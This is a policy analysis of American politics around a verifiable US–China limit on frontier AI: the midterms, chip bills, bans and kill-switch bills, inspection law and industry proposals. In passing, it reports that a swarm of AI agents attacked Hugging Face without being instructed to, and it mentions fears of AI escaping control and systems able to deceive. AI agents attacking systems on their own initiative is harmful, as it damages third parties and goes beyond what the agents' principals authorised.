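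The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from a think tank that opposes most regulation, cautions against reading much into the count. Ohio alone accounted for 21 of the measures, which ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. People's reasons for opposing data centres are also mostly local. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

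The same survey is the best evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Opponents of data centres were more likely to say they would vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump had strongly supported data centres, so some people may have turned against them because they disliked him. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republicans.

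Politicians acted as if the issue mattered. ynet reports that Democrats ran 659 advertisements mentioning data centres this election cycle, after none between 2020 and 2024. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, announced a halt to new permits within about a year of calling his state the future "epicenter of AI development". His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause in name only, promised a moratorium on construction and beat him. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

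Abbott's reversal suggests that public anger can change a politician's position quickly when its target is a building voters can see. A moratorium in Texas could also affect AI development, since the state will have about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, according to one estimate in The Free Press Journal. But the Center for AI Safety expects companies to build in other states, or abroad if the whole country banned construction, and to keep improving their systems with better algorithms in the meantime. Moving data centres abroad would make a limit harder to verify, because inspectors would need access to more countries.

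## Where do American leaders and parties stand on limits for frontier AI?

A senator voting on a verifiable limit needs a view on both how far the United States should deal with China and how far it should restrain its own AI companies. Politicians combine these views in ways that don't fit a single scale from hawk to dove. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, both want to stop China from buying advanced American chips. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and to negotiate with Beijing about it. Donald Trump has let approved Chinese companies buy some advanced chips and has resisted slowing AI down, so he is softer on China than Banks and much less willing to regulate than Sanders.

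| Politician | Dealing with China | Restraining AI at home |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (R) | Agreed to an AI dialogue with Xi Jinping; allows some chip sales | Opposes slowing down; says "I don't mind guardrails" |
| Bernie Sanders (I) | Urges Trump to negotiate limits with Xi | Sponsors a ban on superintelligence and a pause |
| Chris Van Hollen (D) | Led a letter asking for verifiable rules with China | Wants a joint committee of both houses to develop AI proposals |
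| Chuck Schumer (D) | Wants tighter controls on chip exports | Has not said whether he supports a joint committee |
| Elizabeth Warren (D) | Backs three bills to tighten chip controls | – |
| Jim Banks (R) | Champions a ban on selling China the best chips | – |
| John Kennedy (R) | – | Sponsors a bill to require a "kill switch" |
| Rand Paul (R) | – | Blocked Kennedy's bill; proposes a study committee |

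(A dash means that the politician's statement or vote concerned only the other question.)

Some Democrats are willing to make a deal with China but don't want to rely on trust. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The letter Van Hollen led the same month similarly asked for rules that each side could verify.

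### The chip bills

Congress is closest to agreement on what to keep from China. In early December 2026 it was about to vote on three bills that would make advanced chips harder for Chinese companies to get. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators had agreed to attach the bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed.

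The AI Overwatch Act, which grew out of Banks's earlier efforts, would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling China their most advanced chips for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban in an updated version as permanent. The bill would also try to stop Chinese AI companies from renting such chips in other countries' data centres. The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit advanced chips with location tracking, or to monitor their inventory some other way.

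Support for restricting chip exports crosses party lines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced an early version of the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, who will succeed him in January, both wanted chip restrictions in the defence bill. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a milder measure from Banks.

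These bills try to slow China down without slowing the United States, so none of them is a verifiable limit, but they could make one easier to verify. Remote location checks on chips still needed years of work when Scher and Thiergart surveyed them, and the Chip Security Act would give companies a legal reason to start. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of the Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips for American audits. Hostility to China may therefore lead Congress to support the development of part of a verification system, though a treaty would also need some check on chips inside the United States, which exporters don't have to track.

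The chip votes may also help Democrats in a later treaty debate. A senator who fought to keep chips from China can support an agreement without looking naive about Beijing, just as a record of voting for new weapons helped senators who backed arms control. But if the controls made China fall further behind, it would have more reason to reject a cap that preserved the gap.

### Bills to restrain American companies

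The strictest bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get the department's approval before releasing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

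The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system could have one of these capacities before it exceeded human ability in general, so this clause might well apply years before the main ban.

The obvious objection to the bill is that American companies would have to pause whether or not China did. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the pause would not depend on China signing one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an agreement. He and Sanders are doves on AI, so sceptical senators could discount their word that China would comply with a treaty. Sanders thinks cooperation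 is necessary in the end, and he cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as the model.

Even some groups that want a deal with China withheld support from the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had called for Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

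Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a much narrower measure, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy warned that an AI system that improves itself could escape human control. He asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul argued, according to the Turkish news site Anews, that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement that might reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

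The exchange shows that two Republicans can disagree about AI without mentioning China, but it doesn't show how many senators would support Kennedy in an ordinary vote. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have sponsored the similarly named AI Kill Switch Act. A shutdown requirement doesn't limit development, because a company could train a system of any size as long as it could turn it off.

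### The FRONTIER Act

The bill with the best prospects is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold determines who must follow the rules, but the bill does not limit how much computation those developers may use.

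Trahan published an outline of a tougher version on 19 November. Developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in the previous 36 months would have independent assessors on site, with access to staff and unreleased models. The assessors would judge the company's controls for each kind of catastrophic risk and could recommend fixes. If the company's response fell short and the problem persisted, the Commerce Department could hold a hearing and then order it to act. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

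Although this is a domestic safety bill, an agreement with China would need something like it. An American president can't credibly promise that American companies will stay under a cap unless the government knows what they are training. Assessors with access to unreleased models could provide that information. China would still want its own evidence, because it would have little reason to believe assessors who answer to Washington.

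None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that don't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Who may regulate, Congress or the states?

Congress has spent more effort on whether to override, or "preempt", state AI laws than on whether to limit AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By that November, Republicans were looking for another way to preempt those laws, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the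 Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already displace some state laws. None of these steps was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

Democrats moved away from preempting state laws after the midterms. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would instead let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

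The override matters to a limit on frontier AI mainly as something to trade for votes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that ending the differences among state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions, but it suggests how much the industry wants a single set of rules. A president who needed votes for a treaty could offer the override to lawmakers close to the industry, much as earlier presidents offered missiles to lawmakers close to the Pentagon. A federal floor is worth less to companies because they would still face stricter rules in some states, so Democrats who insist on one may be giving up some of their bargaining power.

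The override also divides Republicans. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee passed it with no votes against, but it died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Defying the White House on AI didn't end his career, though his win hardly proves that Republican voters wanted the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back and opposes a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

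### What the new majority wants

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January but have not agreed on an AI policy. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, says that Congress's top priority must be to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Representative Lori Trahan wants audits. Among likely candidates for president in 2028, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland has proposed AI regulations, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California has ordered faster work on a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

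Democrats also disagree about who should write the legislation. Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of the House and Senate, while John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee in the Senate. Jeffries has not ruled out a special panel in the House, but some Democrats who are about to lead existing committees have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. The dispute matters because each extra committee is another place where a bill can be stopped.

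Schumer's 38 to 12 victory over Van Hollen was not a choice between two AI policies, although Van Hollen had asked for verifiable rules with China and Schumer had demanded tighter chip controls. Van Hollen campaigned for changes in how Democrats govern, and the reporters Smith and Worcester don't mention AI in their account of the vote. Van Hollen's public supporters included Sanders, who wants a ban on superintelligence, but also Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan senator with quite different politics. Schumer has promised to concentrate on "costs, chaos, corruption". His control of the Senate's timetable matters more for AI than his margin of victory, since the 1999 test ban vote showed what a majority leader can do with that control.

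A few Republicans will work with Democrats on AI safety. In November Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members. They want to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership, and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Further from the centre, Sanders spoke in September at an AI conference that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, also attended.

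The most important AI-related measure Congress completed in these weeks will help companies build. On 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 for a law that sets deadlines for environmental reviews of pipelines, power lines and data centres. The Senate had already approved it. Fifteen Senate Democrats and 46 House Democrats supported the law, according to the Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). It also aims to make large data centres pay more of the cost of the power lines they need, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). Voters had rejected data centres four weeks earlier almost everywhere they had the chance, and many legislators apparently thought the complaint was about electricity bills.

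### Trump since September

In September 2026 Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using "superintelligence" as his new name for AI.

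Three days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries on the risks and benefits of AI. The dialogue would next meet by November. The two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither step limits AI development, but talks on limits would need a forum like this.

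On 8 November, days after his party lost both houses, Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails." He said he could work with Democrats on them, as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* calls this a sign of some openness, though how much is unclear. Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) had already reported in mid-September that he was not against some guardrails. A day later, Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) reported that he played down the need for new ones. He seems to have held both views throughout and stressed whichever suited the occasion.

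Trump met Xi again in China later in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten understanding that one side describes on television is a very weak international commitment. It also concerns how armies use AI, not how companies develop it, and inspectors would struggle to check whether a commander had thought about a machine's advice or merely approved it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the same month, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", then added, "We have to be careful."

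### Could Trump play against type?

Trump has not proposed a verifiable limit on frontier AI, so his position on one can only be inferred. On AI itself, he would be a credible advocate because he has called fears of it a hoax, and critics could not easily accuse him of wanting a limit for its own sake.

His reputation on China helps him less. He constantly talks about beating China and has said that it should not have Nvidia's best chips. But by May 2026 his administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. He also intervened to save Huang's job during an espionage scandal.

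An invented example shows why the two reputations have to be kept apart. In it, an agreement is worth approving only if the limit is worthwhile and China will comply. Senators give each condition an independent 60 percent chance of being met, so they see a 36 percent chance that both will be. They expect the president to sign 90 percent of agreements whose limit is worthwhile and 10 percent of the rest, regardless of whether China will comply. If he signs, their estimate of the chance that the limit is worthwhile rises to 93 percent, but their estimate of the chance that China will comply stays at 60 percent. They then see a 56 percent chance that both conditions will be met, just short of the 60 percent that the pivotal senator required in the earlier examples.

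If senators thought the president was equally careful about China, the figure would be 87 percent. The agreement would also pass if inspections raised the chance of Chinese compliance from 60 to 70 percent, which would bring the figure to 65 percent. A Democratic president who had fought for chip controls but had always wanted to restrain AI would start with the opposite problem, because senators would believe the president about China but wonder whether the limit was worth having.

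Trump would need other people to vouch for the China part of the deal. Banks would be a good choice, as would Dave McCormick, the Pennsylvania Republican behind the Overwatch Act's restrictions on remote access to chips. Neither has a record of going easy on Beijing. Signing the chip bills would also help. Offering China more chips in return for its signature would hurt, since critics could call the limit an excuse for the sale. Trump would also have to explain what had changed since September. A serious accident or a classified finding that senators could examine themselves would be more convincing than a good meeting with Xi.

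One of his stated reasons for opposing restraint is the fear that guardrails would put the United States behind a China that has none. An agreement that bound both countries would address that fear. But he also says that whoever wins the race wins everything. If he believes this and thinks the United States is ahead "by a lot", he has a reason to refuse even a limit that China would obey. He might accept a cap that froze the American lead, but Beijing would probably resist it.

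### Would Democrats approve his agreement?

Most Democrats in Congress would probably vote for an AI agreement with China signed by Trump if it had real inspections. Sanders, Khanna and Van Hollen have all asked for an agreement with China, and it would be awkward for them to vote against one because Trump signed it. Democrats did not hold Reagan's record against the INF Treaty. Trump said after the leadership vote that Democratic senators had called him about health care and other subjects, and that "we want to make deals too".

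Democrats might still oppose a treaty. Senior Democrats plan to investigate his dealings with Nvidia, and a treaty would arrive during those hearings. Warren and others would look for any concession on chips. Candidates for president in 2028 might not want to give him a success on an issue they hope to run on. Democrats could more easily reject an agreement without inspections by calling it a way to avoid regulation while appearing to act.

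Democrats will also have enough votes to attach a condition to the treaty, and they could require Trump to support a domestic law like the FRONTIER Act before he completes ratification. Democrats would then get audits of American companies, which would help show that those companies were keeping to the cap. But some Republicans who would have followed Trump might then vote no, and the treaty needs at least 11 Republican votes to pass.

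## What changes when the parties to be limited are private companies?

In most arms control treaties, governments limited weapons they owned. A limit on frontier AI would apply to private companies, which own the models, keep trade secrets, and can lobby legislators or turn inspectors away. Three earlier agreements also covered private industry. American companies helped get one through the Senate, opposed another that the government rejected before it reached the Senate, and changed their position on the third.

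### Chemicals, drugs and refrigerants

The Chemical Weapons Convention opens ordinary chemical plants to international inspectors, because some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into products such as inks and pesticides. Senators expected the industry to object. Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, quotes an industry leader who said that whenever he argued for the treaty in a senator's office, "the senator acts surprised".

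The Chemical Manufacturers Association had by then supported the convention for over a decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Its 193 members had more than 90 percent of the country's capacity to produce basic chemicals. The association's president, Fred Webber, told senators that the industry had at first shared many of the worries of the treaty's critics. It had then helped to write the inspection rules and tested them repeatedly in real plants, paying particular attention to protecting trade secrets (Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*).

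The industry also had money at stake. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so American exporters would have suffered if the Senate had rejected it. In a letter reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, Webber put the industry's exports at $60 billion and warned of losing "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". To keep those sales, the companies had to accept paperwork and inspections, but they did not have to give up a product, since none of them sold chemical weapons.

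Opponents of the treaty tried to separate the trade associations from their members. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) claimed that as many as 8,000 companies might face new reporting duties, four times the supporters' estimate, and that most of them knew little about it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* responded to the association's support by warning about sales of dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Someone said in the Senate debate that the main small-business lobby opposed the treaty, but the lobby's vice president called that statement "100% incorrect".

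The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Industry support was only one reason. Robert Dole, who had opposed the treaty as the Republican presidential candidate in 1996, endorsed it just before the vote, and American law already required the army to destroy its chemical weapons. But without Webber, opponents could have claimed to speak for business, and it would have been hard to contradict them.

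Drug companies faced a different choice over biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and in 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The American drug industry's association had supported the chemical treaty, but it opposed routine visits under the protocol. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a living strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and a visitor might carry it away on a swab. Companies would also have lost very little if the United States had stayed out, because the protocol had no trade penalty comparable to the chemical treaty's.

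In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. It is hard to measure how much the companies influenced that decision, because the government also had its own laboratories to protect and some supporters of arms control thought the text was weak. Since the draft never reached the Senate, no senator had to vote against inspecting for germ weapons. The industry made its case to officials while they were still deciding what to accept, much as the Joint Chiefs did with nuclear treaties.

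DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. It spent years arguing that the evidence of this damage was too uncertain to justify regulation, but in September 1986 it said it would support an international limit. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. In March 1988 the Senate approved it by 83 votes to none, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

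Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to profit from a limit on CFCs because it would create a market for costlier substitutes that DuPont was well placed to make. Others give more weight to the science and to the threat of American regulation that would not apply to foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales.

| Agreement | What it would cost the industry | What staying out would cost | Industry's position |
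|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Reports, inspections, some risk to trade secrets | Export sales | For |
| Biological weapons protocol | Visits that might reveal strains and methods | Very little | Against |
| Montreal Protocol | A small product line, with substitutes to come | Trade, and perhaps stricter rules at home than abroad | Against, then for |

Like the drug companies, American AI companies would currently lose nothing if their government stayed out of an agreement. Governments could change this by writing a trade penalty into the agreement. Members might refuse to sell advanced chips to developers in countries that had not joined, or to buy AI services from them. The threat would be serious if the few countries that control the supply of chips and chip-making machines joined.

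How much the companies would have to give up is harder to change. A compute cap would restrict the product that gives them all their value. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company had been preparing to claim a potential market of $30 trillion. People who bought shares on that basis have a strong reason to oppose a limit, even if the chief executive wants one.

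### Inspecting private property

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that government safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. A judge can issue an administrative warrant for this purpose without evidence of wrongdoing if the site was chosen under a reasonable inspection plan. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, but AI development would probably not qualify today.

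Critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention said it would expose Americans to searches without warrants. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, announced a compromise that required a warrant for any involuntary search of an American business. The Senate made this a condition of its approval. It required an administrative warrant for a routine inspection of an unwilling company, and a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection, which another country demands because it suspects cheating.

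The stricter standard therefore applies when the other country is most worried. If China suspected a banned training run in an American data centre, its evidence might come from a spy or an intercepted message, which it would be reluctant to show an American judge. A company that refused entry could gain time to move or delete the evidence. No country demanded a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, so this arrangement has never really been tested.

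The government may have to compensate companies if it takes or discloses their trade secrets, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. The act implementing the chemical weapons treaty lets a company sue the United States if international inspectors' conduct takes its property. A leaked chemical process might cost the government millions of dollars, but the leaked weights of a frontier model (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with the hardware run it) could cost billions. Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should bear that risk.

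The Senate also insisted that no chemical sample collected in the United States be sent to a foreign laboratory. Senators might well want the same rule for code. That would complicate the method in which inspectors repeat part of a developer's work in a data centre both countries trust, unless the data centre was in the United States.

Congress was slow to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it supported the treaty. Inspections of commercial plants in the United States began only in 2000, three years after the Senate approved the treaty. The implementing act also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and critics have warned that other countries could claim the same privilege.

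The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, faces a similar exclusion in the United States. In 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol with the agency that gave inspectors more information and wider access. The Senate approved the protocol in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. It excludes activities "of direct national security significance" to the United States, and the American government decides which activities qualify.

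That exclusion did little harm because the United States may legally have nuclear weapons, so the inspectors weren't there to catch it. Washington accepted inspections largely to show that American nuclear companies would bear some of the same burden as German and Japanese ones. But under an AI agreement, China would want to know whether the Pentagon or one of its contractors was training a system above the cap, and a broad exclusion would let a president hide a training run by giving the developer a defence contract. Beijing would presumably demand an exclusion too. Inspectors could still count the chips at an excluded site and check the links between them without learning what the chips were doing, which might be the most that either country would allow.

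Inspectors do not need a warrant if a company consents. Congress could make consent a condition of a licence to train frontier systems, although courts limit which rights a government can require companies to give up in exchange for a licence. Developers often rent their computing power, so an inspector might also need the data centre owner's consent.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them unnamed. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee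 Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

The pacing letter asked for the ability to slow down, which people can support without wanting to use it. The letter also did not represent the whole industry. Days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had signed a letter praising open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign the open-weight letter, as Willison noted. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter, his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

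In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

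Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also expressed support, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Musk's version would limit releases but not development, so it would do little to satisfy a rival government.

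Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman wrote that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company gained too much power through it. He and Amodei then took their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September, an unusual audience for company executives. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman repeated there that people must stay in control. As permanent members, the United States and China can each veto a council resolution, so the appearance could publicise a limit but not bring one closer without their governments' support.

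By the end of November, both companies had made more specific proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he proposed an American law that would require testing and let regulators block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power, and would let a company pass each threshold only if its safety measures had improved to match. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

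OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested on 22 November that companies base common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). The standard formula is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so a lower perplexity means a better model. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

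A limit based on perplexity would be harder to verify than a compute cap. Inspectors can count chips without touching a model, but to measure perplexity they would have to run the model on a test text that both countries accepted, and make sure that the developer had not hidden a better model. The companies' preference for a perplexity limit may be sensible on safety grounds, since compute is a crude guide to what a system can do. But American and Chinese legislators would have to accept closer inspection of their own companies' most valuable property.

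### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

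The accord contains no limit on development. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", which suggests that he objected to slowing down, not to audits. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology changes (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). A senator who wanted such a law could quote that line to the president and all six companies.

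American antitrust law gives the companies a practical reason to want Congress involved. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, so an agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop at a common threshold might be illegal. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A bill could give the companies legal protection for a shared limit, which they can't get on their own, in return for inspections.

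### What they did about state laws

The companies' conduct on state bills is a useful check on what they say, because those bills could have bound them. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

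OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, won several of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not quite endorse it. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

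A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not and asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Amodei has also cited Anthropic's support for New York's RAISE Act and for SB 315, a 2026 bill on frontier AI in Illinois. OpenAI's president was a major funder of the super PAC that campaigned against the RAISE Act's co-author.

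Anthropic's record is therefore more consistent than OpenAI's, but until 2026 it consisted mostly of supporting transparency. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had concentrated on modest measures because most policymakers wanted a laissez-faire approach. That is plausible, but a company that preferred modest measures would have reason to give the same explanation.

Transparency laws may not change much by themselves. Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* treats this as a sign that companies will give regulators one account and use another "for real". A kinder explanation is that a company's lawyers write more carefully when the state can punish a false statement.

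Both companies have since asked for stronger rules than the ones they accepted. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including evaluations that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training goes beyond anything in SB 1047. A general request to Congress is easy for them to make. If the companies mean it, they will lobby for such a bill in 2027 once it has been introduced, includes a fine and is up for a committee vote.

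The earlier dispute over state laws could return at that point. Amodei wants a federal law that states can add to. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already said that any override of state law should be "surgical". Other companies may support a strict federal bill only if it replaces the state laws.

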